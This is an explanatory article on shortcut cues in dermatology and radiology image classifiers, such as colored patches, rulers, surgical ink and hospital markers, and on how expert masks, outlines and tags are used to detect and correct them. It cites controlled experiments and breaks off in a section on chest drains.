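# Correcting shortcut cues in dermatology and radiology models with expert annotations

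## What is a shortcut cue in a medical image, and what can an expert's mark do about it?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a probability for each of several labels, such as "benign" and "malignant". To train one, developers feed a neural network thousands of labeled images, and an optimization procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The network can learn to use any feature that helps predict the label, whether or not that feature is a sign of disease. Medical images contain many things besides signs of disease, such as rulers, ink, stickers, lettering, tubes and the grain of a particular scanner.

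A shortcut cue is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) defines the problem in nearly the same terms and lists other names for it, including spurious correlations, confounders and "Clever Hans" behavior (after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's posture).

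Clinicians can easily tell a ruler from a tumor, and one remedy for shortcut cues tries to use that knowledge in training. Experts mark regions of the training images as relevant or irrelevant to the diagnosis, and developers add an explanation penalty, a training term that grows when the classifier relies on the irrelevant regions. How well this can work depends heavily on what information the marks contain.

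### Skin photographs and chest radiographs

Dermoscopy is a way of photographing skin without surface reflection, so that deeper structures show. The main public source of dermoscopic images is the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) archive, which holds over 500,000 public images. Only a minority of these are dermoscopic. *IMA++* (Abhishek, Kawahara and Hamarneh, 2025) puts the number of public dermoscopic images at somewhat more than 120,000. Most of the non-dermoscopic images come from a 2024 competition that used whole-body photography.

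Much of the work on correcting skin classifiers uses a smaller set of images that Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2020) drew from the archive for *Interpretations are Useful*. The set has 21,654 images, each diagnosed by histopathology (laboratory examination of the removed tissue) or by expert consensus. They left out another 2,247 images because the diagnosis was unknown or uncertain.

Labels for chest radiographs usually have a weaker basis. Two large public collections are CheXpert, with 224,314 images from 65,240 patients, and NIH-CXR14, with 112,120 images from 30,805 patients. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues, 2022) reports that software extracted the labels in both collections from radiologists' written reports. The label "pneumothorax" (a collapsed lung) therefore records what a report contained, and the patient may already have been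 under treatment when the radiographer took the image. Treatment often involves a chest drain, a tube that lets the trapped air out, and the drain is plainly visible in the image. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues suspect that labeling images this way is partly how shortcut cues get into the large collections.

### What a colored patch is worth to a classifier

The set that Rieger and colleagues used contains 19,372 benign and 2,282 malignant images. About half of the benign ones show a colored patch, a bright round sticker on the skin beside the lesion. None of the malignant ones do. (Some papers call the patch a band-aid; Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, identify it as a color calibration chart.)

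Before anyone looks at a picture from this set, the chance that it shows a malignant lesion is 2,282 out of 21,654, or about 11%. Suppose that exactly half of the benign images, 9,686, have a patch. Then:

- If a patch is present, the lesion is benign with certainty, since 0 of 9,686 such images are malignant.
- If no patch is present, 9,686 benign and 2,282 malignant images remain, and the chance of malignancy is 2,282 out of 11,968, or about 19%.

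In a fresh download of the data, Nauta and colleagues found slightly different counts, with patches in 8,973 of 19,298 benign images (46%) and in none of the 2,506 malignant ones. By the same calculation, the chance of malignancy rises from 11.5% across all images to 19.5% among those without a patch.

Using the patch as a cue directly lowers the loss that training minimizes. For classifiers this is usually the cross-entropy loss, the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the network gave to the correct label. A network that ignored the image and always predicted a 10.5% chance of malignancy would have a loss of about 0.337 on this set. If it used only the presence of a patch, predicting 0% with one and 19.1% without, the loss would fall by a fifth, to about 0.269, without any information from the lesion. A sticker of uniform bright color is also much easier for a network to detect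 than an irregular border or a faint change of pigment.

The shortcut becomes a problem when a malignant lesion and a patch appear together. Nauta and colleagues note that this could happen, for example, if someone applies the patch before the diagnosis is known. The training data contain no images of malignant lesions with patches, so training never discouraged the network from treating a patch as proof that the lesion is harmless.

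### Scoring a rule that uses only the patch

In the extreme case, a classifier would call a lesion benign if there is a patch and malignant if there is none. Real classifiers also use the lesion, but the extreme case shows what each of the usual measures can reveal.

Accuracy, the share of images classified correctly, is a poor measure of performance when one label is rare. A model that called every lesion in this set benign would be 89% accurate but miss every cancer. Researchers therefore tend to report other measures.

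**AUC** is the chance that a classifier scores a random diseased image above a random healthy one, with ties counting as half; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Under the patch-only rule, the malignant image scores higher when the benign image has a patch, which is half the time, and the two tie otherwise. The AUC is therefore 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, which looks like modest diagnostic skill.

**F1** combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. Precision is the share of images flagged as malignant that are malignant, and recall is the share of malignant images that the classifier flags. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is low if either is low. The patch-only rule flags every cancer (recall 1) but also 9,686 harmless lesions (precision 0.19), so its F1 is 0.32. Flagging every image would give an F1 of 0.19.

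**Worst-group accuracy** is the measure designed for shortcut cues. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, divide images into groups, one for each combination of label and cue, and report the accuracy in the group where the model does worst. The patch-only rule correctly classifies every benign image with a patch and every malignant image without one, but it misclassifies every benign image without a patch, so its worst-group accuracy is 0. The ISIC data has no malignant images with a patch, so worst-group accuracy on the original images cannot measure the most dangerous error, which is classifying a malignant lesion as benign because a patch is present.

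### Internal tests and held-out sites

Developers normally test a classifier on images set aside at random before training, as Nauta and colleagues did with a fifth of theirs. Random selection gives the test images the same patches in the same proportions, so the patch-only rule has an AUC of 0.75 on both the training and test images. This kind of internal test cannot distinguish a classifier that recognizes melanoma from one that recognizes patches.

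Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on test data drawn from the same distribution as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. Their toy example is a network trained to tell stars from moons, in pictures where stars are always at the top right or bottom left and moons are in the other two corners. Shape and position predict the label equally well in these pictures, so only a test with the positions changed can reveal which one the designers intended.

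In medicine, the natural way to run such a test is with a held-out site, a hospital or clinic that supplied test images but no training images. At a clinic that never uses colored patches, the patch-only rule gives every lesion the same score, and its AUC drops to 0.5. The equivalent of the patch in radiographs is the hospital token, a lead marker or printed text that reveals where or how the image was taken. Geirhos and colleagues explain that a model can use the token to identify the hospital, then predict pneumonia fairly well from that hospital's usual rate. At a new hospital, the token is unfamiliar, so the prediction has no basis.

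Testing at a held-out site is still an imperfect way to detect shortcut cues. The site's patients, equipment and labeling habits differ too, so a fall in AUC does not prove that a shortcut cue was to blame. Some cues are also common to many sites. Chest drains appear wherever doctors treat collapsed lungs, so a classifier that relies on them may score well at a new hospital. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues trained on CheXpert and tested on both CheXpert and NIH-CXR14, but they also built separate test sets with and without drains, a comparison that changing hospitals alone would not have provided.

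### Masks and attribution maps

All work on correction uses two kinds of picture, which are easy to confuse because both look like an overlay on the original image.

A mask comes from outside the model and marks each pixel as relevant or irrelevant to the diagnosis. If a ruler fills the bottom 20 rows of a 224 by 224 pixel image, its mask would mark 4,480 of the 50,176 pixels as irrelevant.

An attribution map is a heat map, computed from the model, that estimates how much each part of the image contributed to the output. If the map for a benign mole is brightest over the sticker beside it, the classifier probably relied on the sticker. This is not certain, because there are several ways to compute such a map and each gives only an estimate. An explanation penalty raises the training loss where the map shows high attribution on pixels that the expert's mask marks as irrelevant.

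### Three kinds of annotation

**A mark on what is irrelevant** is the most direct correction. Someone outlines the ruler or the patch, and the outline becomes a mask that is added to the training example. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) formulates this as replacing the pair (image, label) with a triple (image, label, mask). The mask shows that a cue is present and where it is. In principle, this correction can work even if the cue never appears with the other label, because the mask identifies the irrelevant pixels directly and no counterexamples are needed.

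Such a mark covers only what someone outlined. Heo and colleagues observe that the benign ISIC images with patches also differ from the rest in scale, which a mask over the patch does not correct. Marking is also difficult when a cue overlaps the lesion. If ink runs across a mole, the same pixels contain both the ink and the evidence, so a mark that rules out the ink also rules out the evidence.

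Not all marks used to correct shortcuts come from experts. Software, rather than dermatologists, produced the patch masks that Rieger and colleagues used and released for others to reuse. A segmentation program cut each image into regions, and rules then picked out those whose average color was far from that of typical Caucasian skin.

**A mark on what is relevant**, such as a lesion or lung outline, implies that everything outside it is irrelevant, including cues that nobody has noticed yet. This is an advantage over outlining rulers one by one. But the outline doesn't rule out cues inside it, such as a chest drain lying across the lung or scanner noise, which covers the whole film. It can also exclude real evidence, such as a change in the skin just beyond a lesion's visible border.

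An outline also doesn't explain the diagnosis, because it shows where the mole is but not which of its features matter. More detailed marks exist but are scarce. The ISIC Archive lists a set of 248 lesions that researchers used to study how well experts agree on whether particular diagnostic features are present and where they are.

Ordinary lesion outlines are far more common, and they are made in different ways. The collection that Abhishek and colleagues assembled has 17,684 outlines on 14,967 images. Human experts traced some by hand and made others with a fill tool whose settings they chose. Software drew the rest, and a person accepted each one. Reviewers labeled as experts in the collection checked about 70% of the outlines, and novices checked the others.

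**A tag** records only that a cue is present somewhere in the image. It takes the least work of the three to produce and may not require a clinician. Two data science students with no experience of medical imaging tagged the drains in CheXpert for Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues, comparing their answers and discarding images on which they could not agree. For NIH-CXR14, a board-certified radiologist supplied the drain tags. Software can also produce tags. The 10,480 images of MILK10k, a skin collection in the ISIC Archive, come with machine-estimated probabilities for hair, gel and pen ink. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), a language model rates which of a network's internal features look spurious, and those features then provide the tags.

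Tags can be used to sort images into groups and compute worst-group accuracy. They can also change training. Sagawa and colleagues give each training example a group label alongside its diagnosis, and minimize the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss instead of the average over all images. The method uses no pixel locations, so it depends entirely on having examples that break the usual pairing of cue and diagnosis.

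Some of those examples are missing from the ISIC set, which has no malignant images with patches, and reweighting can't make up for an empty group. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) fills this gap for evaluation by pasting patches into malignant validation and test images. A developer with tags could also drop every image that has a patch, but that would discard about 9,700 benign images, or 45% of the set.

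Experts cannot draw either sort of mark around a cue they cannot see. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) distinguishes visible artifacts, such as skin markings and drains, from subtle, invisible signals that networks can exploit, including traces of a patient's age, sex or race. A tag may still be available, because hospital records usually contain the patient's age and sex and often the make of the scanner.

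## Which irrelevant cues do skin cancer classifiers use?

Rulers, ink, dark corners and skin tone, unlike the colored patch, can appear with either diagnosis, though they may be more common with one. They help a classifier less during training, but some still change its output a great deal.

Experiments on these cues usually report sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of malignant lesions that the classifier flags, and specificity is the share of benign lesions that it leaves unflagged. Both depend on a threshold, the score above which the classifier labels a lesion malignant. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a cue that raises every score by a similar amount can greatly reduce specificity but hardly change the AUC.

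### Rulers and scale bars

Doctors put a ruler beside a lesion to record its size. Attia and Mukherjee (2026) point out in *CAMEO* that doctors measure the lesions that worry them, so rulers correlate with malignancy for reasons unrelated to how the lesion looks.

Rieger and colleagues found some sort of measure, such as a ruler, in 13% of the malignant images and 5% of the benign ones in their ISIC set, in what they call a very rough count. By that count, about 297 malignant and 969 benign images would have a ruler, and a lesion beside a ruler would be malignant 23% of the time, compared with 10.5% in the whole set. A classifier that used only the presence of a ruler would have an AUC of 0.54, compared with 0.75 for one that used only colored patches. The networks learned this link even though it was weak, including the network that Rieger and colleagues had penalized for using colored patches.

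People usually trace the story that a skin cancer classifier had learned to detect rulers to Narla, Kuprel and colleagues (2018), *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions*, a three-page reply to two letters in a dermatology journal. Its abstract refers to "possible pitfalls" in general terms and doesn't mention rulers or an experiment. Retellings make stronger claims. Physics World's *Deep learning for disease diagnosis confounded by image labels*, for example, says the network "was discovered to actually be looking for the presence of a ruler". Controlled experiments are a much better basis for judging the size of the effect.

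Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021), in *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, tested Moleanalyzer-pro, a commercial classifier trained on more than 150,000 images. It is a convolutional neural network (CNN), the standard type of network for images at the time. The test images showed 130 lesions, of which 107 were nevi (benign moles) and 23 were melanomas. The team made six copies of every image, digitally added a scale bar from a different manufacturer to each copy, and kept the original without a bar, for 910 images in all.

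Without a bar, the classifier had a sensitivity of 87.0% and a specificity of 87.9%. Four of the six bars cut specificity to between 0% and 43.9%. At 0%, the classifier classified all 107 harmless moles as melanomas. Sensitivity did not change significantly with any bar, but with only 23 melanomas, a modest change would have been hard to detect.

The AUC was 0.953 without a bar. Only two bars lowered it significantly, one to 0.848 and the other to 0.520, which is close to chance. At least two of the bars that reduced specificity therefore pushed moles over the threshold without clearly changing the ranking. Two bars had no significant effect on specificity, so a test with a single ruler design could easily have missed the problem.

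### Surgical ink

Doctors draw on the skin to show where a lesion is, often before cutting it out, and they mostly cut out lesions they suspect are cancerous. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) measured how the ink affects the performance of a CNN approved as a medical device in Europe and trained on more than 120,000 dermoscopic images. The team imaged 130 lesions (107 nevi and 23 melanomas) with and without marks in gentian violet, a purple surgical dye.

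Specificity fell from 84.1% on the unmarked images to 45.8% on the marked ones, as false alarms rose from 17 to 58 of the 107 moles. Sensitivity rose from 95.7% to 100%, which is one more melanoma caught. The AUC fell only from 0.969 to 0.922, because most melanomas still scored above most moles when all of them had ink. A clinic that inked every lesion could therefore avoid many of the extra false alarms by raising the threshold. That would not work for a clinic that inked only some lesions, since an inked mole could then score higher than an unmarked melanoma.

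The team also cropped the ink out of the images by hand. Specificity rose to 97.2% (three false alarms) and the AUC to 0.993, both better than for the unmarked originals. Neither set contains ink, so ink cannot explain the difference. Cropping also removes whatever else surrounds the lesion and makes the lesion fill more of the picture, and either change could have helped.

Attribution maps linked the blue ink markings to the false alarms. Winkler and colleagues (2019) suggest as a possible cause that ink was more common in the melanoma images used for training.

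### Producing the ink and ruler effects on purpose

The model and its training images are proprietary, so outsiders cannot count how many of the images contain ink. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei (2022), in *Skin Deep Unlearning*, used public data to build a classifier with the same fault. They took 35,574 images from two ISIC competitions, removed every benign image with ink, and duplicated each malignant image with ink 20 times, randomly altering the copies. They made a second training set for rulers in a similar way, with 18 duplicates instead of 20.

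Each image needed a tag, which the researchers supplied themselves. They found much of the ink with a color threshold and the rest by eye. The threshold failed on rulers because hairs have similar pixel values, so they tagged all the rulers by hand. They describe both jobs as quick and say that untrained people can often spot these artifacts.

They tested on the 130 lesions from the ink experiment, adding rulers digitally for the second test. They report that some of the ink was also digital. The AUC fell from 0.990 on plain images to 0.902 with ink, and from 0.999 to 0.831 with rulers. An imbalance in the training data is therefore enough to create the effect. The size of the drop is less informative, because the researchers chose the number of duplicates to imitate the earlier results. A network trained on the unaltered ISIC dataset might lose much less.

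They then tried three methods of removing the fault using only the tags. In each, a small extra network predicts from the main network's internal features whether the cue is present, and training pushes the main network toward features that make this prediction impossible. *Learning Not to Learn* and *Turning a Blind Eye* do this with different loss terms, and the third method combines the two. The table gives mean AUCs over six training runs.

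| Training method | Ink test: plain | Ink test: with ink | Ruler test: plain | Ruler test: with ruler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.990 | 0.902 | 0.999 | 0.831 |
| *Learning Not to Learn* | 0.991 | 0.957 | 0.997 | 0.874 |
| *Turning a Blind Eye* | 0.998 | 0.917 | 0.992 | 0.938 |
| Hybrid | 0.998 | 0.949 | 0.999 | 0.958 |

Each method recovered only part of the loss, and the one that worked best for ink worked worst for rulers. These methods don't need pixel locations, so they are a useful baseline for corrections that require someone to draw masks around the same cues.

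### Dark corners and the make of the instrument

A dermatoscope, a handheld microscope for examining skin, often darkens the corners of an image because its lens and contact plate block light at the edge of the sensor. Attia and Mukherjee note that the shape of the dark ring differs between devices, and so between clinics. If one clinic contributes more melanomas than another, the ring can predict the diagnosis, just as a hospital token predicts pneumonia.

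Sies, Winkler and colleagues (2021), in *Dark corner artefact and diagnostic performance of a market-approved neural network*, added small, medium and large dark corners to images of 233 lesions, 60 of them malignant, and tested Moleanalyzer-pro on them. Small and medium corners made little difference. Large ones lowered specificity from 96.5% to 87.9%, which is 15 more false alarms among 173 benign lesions. The rise in sensitivity from 90.0% to 96.7% was not statistically significant, and the AUC stayed at 0.96. The effect of large corners was far smaller than that of ink or the worse scale bars.

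Dark corners are only one trace of the instrument. The ISIC organizers told Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei that an image's dimensions are linked to its origin, so the two researchers used dimensions as a stand-in for the instrument and trained networks to discard that information. This time they did not skew the training data. In *Turning a Blind Eye*, this method raised the AUC of one type of network (ResNeXt-101) from 0.768 to 0.857 on clinical photographs from a held-out site, the Asan Medical Center in Seoul, but lowered that of another (ResNet-101) from 0.704 to 0.617. These results do not easily support the conclusion that the instrument held the networks back. The Seoul images also differ from the training images in much more than the instrument, since they are ordinary photographs rather than dermoscopic ones and show mainly South Korean patients.

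### Skin tone and hair

The color of the healthy skin around a lesion is not a sign of melanoma, but a network can use it as evidence if one diagnosis appears more often on lighter skin in the training images. Attia and Mukherjee tested for this with HAM10000, a public collection of 10,015 dermoscopic images, mostly of light skin, from a clinic in Austria and a practice in Australia. They trained a CNN on 774 melanomas and 774 other lesions. Then they replaced the skin around each of 150 lesions with synthetic skin in six tones, from very light to deep brown.

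The predicted label changed in 19.8% of the combinations of lesion and tone. For one lesion that was not a melanoma, the estimated probability of melanoma rose from 0.46 to 0.90 when the background darkened.

Skin tone may not account for all of these changes. A new background also removes any ruler, ink or hair around the lesion. The lesion outlines are another problem, because they came from the classifier's own attribution maps. Attia and Mukherjee compared 2,332 of these outlines with ones drawn by dermatologists and found that, on average, the two shared only 42% of the total area they covered. Some of the swaps must have repainted part of the lesion or left much of the original skin in place.

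CAMEO is a training method that adds copies of the training images with repainted backgrounds. It cut the share of changed labels from 19.8% to 5.4% without significantly reducing accuracy on ordinary images. Random backgrounds that did not match any human skin tone worked about as well as realistic ones (81.6% versus 81.0% accuracy on swapped images), so the benefit seems to come from breaking the link between background and diagnosis.

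The benefit almost disappeared on real images of darker skin. Attia and Mukherjee assembled 100 such images from the ISIC Archive, half of them melanomas. The ordinary classifier got 64% right and the CAMEO classifier 66%. A third classifier, trained on all 6,998 available images with no repainting, got 82%, which Attia and Mukherjee attributed to its more varied training images. So a classifier can become much less sensitive to artificial background changes but hardly improve for the patients the method was meant to help.

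They also tried to sort their ordinary test images by skin tone, using a standard color measurement, but gave up because many of the images classed as dark were dark from shadows, hair or the pigment of the lesion.

There is less evidence that classifiers use hair. *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets* (Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues, 2019) lists hair, gel bubbles and ruler marks among the artifacts that could inflate a model's results, but it does not test hair separately. Rulers are linked to melanoma because clinicians tend to measure lesions that worry them, but no similar clinical habit obviously links hair to melanoma. Hair does vary with age, sex and part of the body, which are related to melanoma risk, so it could be a crude clue to real risk factors rather than purely an artifact.

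### Classifying lesions that nobody can see

Bissoto and colleagues covered the lesion and checked whether a network could still learn the diagnosis from the rest of the image, whereas the experiments above each tested a cue that someone already suspected. They used 2,594 ISIC images and 872 images from the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy, a teaching collection. The ISIC images already had lesion outlines, and software drew outlines for the Atlas images.

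They covered the images in three stages:

- Blacking out the pixels inside the lesion leaves its silhouette and the surrounding skin.
- A black rectangle over the whole lesion hides the shape of its border, though the size of the rectangle still shows roughly how large the lesion is.
- A rectangle of at least 250 by 250 pixels, in an image of 299 by 299, hides the size of most lesions too. It covers about 70% of the picture.

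For each stage, the team trained a new network on the covered images and tested it on images covered in the same way. Performance dropped as they hid more of each image, but even at the last stage the AUC was above the 0.67 that 157 German dermatologists had scored on complete images in an earlier benchmark. Completely black images gave an AUC of 0.5, as expected from chance. When the team trained on ISIC images and tested on the Atlas, the scores were lower but followed the same pattern, which suggests that the two collections share some cues.

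The comparison with dermatologists is weaker evidence than it seems, because the dermatologists judged a different set of 100 images and gave only yes-or-no answers. Their "AUC" is therefore the average of their sensitivity and specificity, as Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei explain. The comparison with 0.5 is sounder, and it is enough to prove that parts of these images away from the lesion predict the diagnosis.

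The experiment cannot show which parts of the remaining image the classifier used. Attia and Mukherjee cite it as evidence implicating rulers, ink, hair and frame borders, but Bissoto and colleagues left identifying the artifacts to future work. Some of the remaining information may also have been legitimate. Bissoto and colleagues used rectangles larger than 250 pixels where a lesion needed them, so the biggest lesions were still recognizable as big, and size is a real sign of melanoma. The surrounding skin might also show age or sun damage. Bissoto and colleagues think it unlikely that any medically useful information was left, because none of the standard diagnostic checklists could be applied to the covered images.

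The result also doesn't show how much a network uses the surroundings when the lesion is visible. These networks were trained only on the surroundings. A network trained on whole images might rely heavily on the surroundings, or it might barely use them because the lesion is so much more informative.

Bissoto and colleagues also ran the opposite experiment, giving networks maps of five features that dermatologists look for, such as streaks and the pigment network (a mesh of brown lines). Networks given only these maps did worse than networks given only the skin around a covered lesion. Adding the maps to the complete image did not improve on the image alone. This may be partly because the maps show where a feature is but not whether it looks typical or abnormal. Still, the result is discouraging for anyone hoping to draw a network toward the right evidence by supplying expert marks as an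 extra input. An explanation penalty instead uses the marks to change what the training rewards.

### Adding the cue, removing it or hiding the lesion

Adding a cue is the most convincing of the three tests for showing that a particular classifier responds to it. The lesion stays the same, so any change in the score must come from the addition. In principle, the classifier could be reacting to something unfamiliar rather than to a learned association. The scale bars offer some evidence against this, since two of the six had no significant effect on specificity, so the mere presence of an overlay isn't always disruptive. The test cannot estimate how much the cue contributed to the classifier's score on a benchmark, because that depends on how many of the benchmark's images contain it.

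Removing the cue from images that naturally have it comes closer to answering that question, but something has to replace it. Cropping changes the scale of the lesion, and a painted background can itself become a cue. An early version of CAMEO filled the backgrounds of its training images with a single color. The resulting classifier was 78.7% accurate on ordinary images but 56.4% on test lesions surrounded by textured synthetic skin.

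Of the three methods, only hiding the lesion can reveal cues nobody has thought of. Bissoto and colleagues trained a new network for each stage, so their experiment tests the dataset and not any classifier that a clinic might use. To test a particular classifier, a developer could train it on whole images and cover the lesion with a black rectangle only at test time. If the classifier still made confident diagnoses, that would be a clear warning that it uses the background. A drop to guesswork wouldn't rule this out, because the unfamiliar rectangle might disrupt a classifier that normally does use the background.

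As recently as September 2026, CAMEO's ordinary classifier, trained on a standard public collection, still changed its answer with the background. That classifier is a conventional CNN of a design published in 2019, so its result does not settle how foundation models (large networks pretrained on broad collections of data) or vision-language models (which handle both images and text) respond to the same cues. Training on images from more clinics should weaken a cue found at only one of them, such as a particular shape of dark corner, but it may do little about rulers if doctors everywhere measure the lesions that worry them. Researchers could run the paired tests with ink and scale bars on these newer models without changing the tests' design, because they need only the images and the model's output.

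## Which irrelevant cues do radiology classifiers use?

A radiograph contains many traces of the hospital and equipment that produced it. Hospital tokens are the most obvious, but many others are spread over the whole image, so nobody could outline them as they could a ruler or a colored patch.

### Recognizing the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested pneumonia classifiers at held-out sites. They used 158,323 chest radiographs from three US hospital systems: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from Indiana University's network. Software extracted the labels from written reports for NIH and Mount Sinai, and human curators did so for Indiana.

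Pneumonia was labeled in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% (39 images) of the Indiana images. The gap probably reflects differences in both how common pneumonia was and how it was labeled. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable machines, which radiographers take to inpatients too ill to travel to the radiology department, while the Indiana patients were all outpatients. The Mount Sinai software also counted a report as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

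A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai image as more likely to show pneumonia than every NIH image does well on the two collections combined, even though it ignores the lungs. About 91% of the images with pneumonia come from Mount Sinai and about 80% of those without it come from the NIH, so the rule has an AUC of about 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 on their test images.

To use this rule, a network must recognize the hospital, which proved easy. The team trained a CNN to identify the hospital, and it was correct for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH test images (99.95%) and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai (99.98%).

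Three networks learned to detect pneumonia, one from NIH images, one from Mount Sinai images and one from both. This allowed five comparisons between performance on new images from the training hospitals and performance on images from elsewhere.

| Training images | Internal AUC | Held-out site | AUC there | Significant drop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | Mount Sinai | 0.695 | Yes |
| NIH | 0.750 | Indiana | 0.725 | No |
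| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | NIH | 0.717 | Yes |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | Indiana | 0.756 | No |
| Both | 0.931 | Indiana | 0.815 | Yes |

The two non-significant results are weak evidence that the networks transferred well. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia images, so the 95% confidence interval for the NIH network there was wide, from 0.644 to 0.807.

The internal test AUC of 0.931 for the network trained on both collections was far too high an estimate of how well it would do on new patients. On Mount Sinai images alone its AUC was 0.805, and on NIH images alone it was 0.733, about the same as the networks trained at a single hospital. Most of the apparent gain came from ranking Mount Sinai patients above NIH patients. Still, this network had the highest AUC of the three in Indiana, so there is no sign that combining the hospitals made it worse for new patients.

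### Changing only the pneumonia rates

Hospitals differ in many ways, so the team also ran an experiment that varied only the pneumonia rate at each hospital. The study's preprint, *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018), reports the results. The team drew five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall rate at 5% while changing how the cases were divided between the hospitals. In the table, the "hospital alone" column gives the AUC, calculated from these rates, of a rule that uses only the hospital to predict pneumonia.

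| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | Hospital alone | Internal AUC | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the rates were equal, the networks performed almost the same on the internal and Indiana data. As the rates grew further apart, performance improved internally but not on the Indiana data. The Indiana AUCs were lower for all four unequal groups than for the equal one, which suggests that the networks may have learned the shortcut in place of some real signs of disease, but the confidence intervals overlap too much to be sure.

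This result is the study's clearest evidence that a network will use the hospital as a cue when that helps it predict the label. A developer who knows which hospital each image came from can address this without masks by choosing training images so that disease rates match across hospitals, though that means discarding many images.

### What gives the hospital away

Attribution maps for the network that predicted which hospital an image came from were especially bright over each hospital's metal left-right markers and in the corners.

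Covering the tokens would probably not have stopped the network from identifying the hospital. Zech and colleagues divided each of 100 NIH radiographs into a grid of 49 cells and calculated the network's prediction from each cell alone. On average, 35.7 of the 49 cells identified the NIH with at least 95% certainty, and every image had at least 21 such cells. The calculation somewhat overstates how widespread the clues are, because each cell in the network's last layer also draws on the surrounding image, so a cell near a token may be responding to the token. The researchers suggest that differences in image processing or file compression could explain the clues that don't come from tokens.

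Training at a single hospital doesn't remove irrelevant cues either. Within Mount Sinai, a CNN distinguished portable radiographs taken on inpatient wards from those taken in the emergency department with no errors on 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% versus 32.8%). Only afterward, when they looked through the images, did the researchers find that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers and that the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed.

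### COVID-19 classifiers and where their images came from

The Mount Sinai and NIH data each included patients with and without pneumonia. But many early COVID-19 classifiers were trained on positive images from one source and negative images from another, so any cue that identified an image's source also identified its diagnosis.

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt classifiers that detect COVID-19 in radiographs, training networks on each of two datasets and testing them on both. The first dataset combined 408 positive radiographs, collected from websites and figures in scientific papers, with the NIH collection, which contains only negatives. The second came entirely from the Valencia region of Spain, with 1,596 positive images from several hospitals and 96,270 negative images from a single hospital.

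The networks trained on the first dataset lost half of their predictive performance on the second. This presumably means half of the margin above chance, since halving even a perfect AUC would give 0.5, which is chance level. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did well on test images from their own dataset and poorly on the other dataset, although the researchers had expected images from one region to offer fewer shortcuts.

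They tested several other explanations for the drop. Simpler networks did no better. Counting a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 didn't help either, so the networks weren't failing merely because some infected patients had normal-looking lungs.

DeGrave and colleagues computed attribution maps to find out which features the networks used. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also frequently highlighted left-right markers and arrows that appeared only in the images from publications. Image edges, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart mattered too. Radiologists do not routinely use these areas to look for COVID-19, and the team thinks their importance to the networks reflects differences in how the patients were positioned.

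In a second method, the team trained a generative adversarial network, which learns to produce realistic images, to make negative radiographs look like the positive set, and the reverse. The network changed how cloudy the lungs looked, which is a real sign of the disease, but it also frequently added or removed markers and altered the brightness of the borders. The classifiers reliably gave the altered images the opposite label, so these changes must have included most of what the classifiers relied on.

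Neither method isolates the effect of one feature, so the team also edited images by hand. When they swapped the markers between a positive and a negative radiograph, the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. They also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size as a control. None had as large an effect on the positive image, and only four had a larger one on the negative image. In another negative radiograph, moving the shoulders to the top corners, where they usually appeared in the positive set, multiplied the odds by about 700. These results are for individual images and don't estimate the average effect.

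Shortcuts may also explain some of the performance that the classifiers retained at the new hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognize a patient's sex and the direction the X-ray beam passed through the chest about as well in outside images as in images from their training source. Either cue could have helped the classifiers on both sets of images if it was linked to COVID-19 in both.

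In a 2021 article from the University of Washington's Allen School, Janizek explains that existing techniques for weakening the association between data source and diagnosis fail when the two match perfectly. The colored patches in ISIC images pose a similar problem because no malignant image has one. DeGrave adds that doctors probably used these COVID-19 classifiers rarely, if at all, because they usually relied on laboratory tests.

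### Chest drains and collapsed lungs

A chest drain is linked to pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) at every hospital, unlike a hospital token. But the patients who most need a diagnosis are those with an undetected pneumothorax, and they don't have a drain yet, so the drain can't help a classifier identify them.

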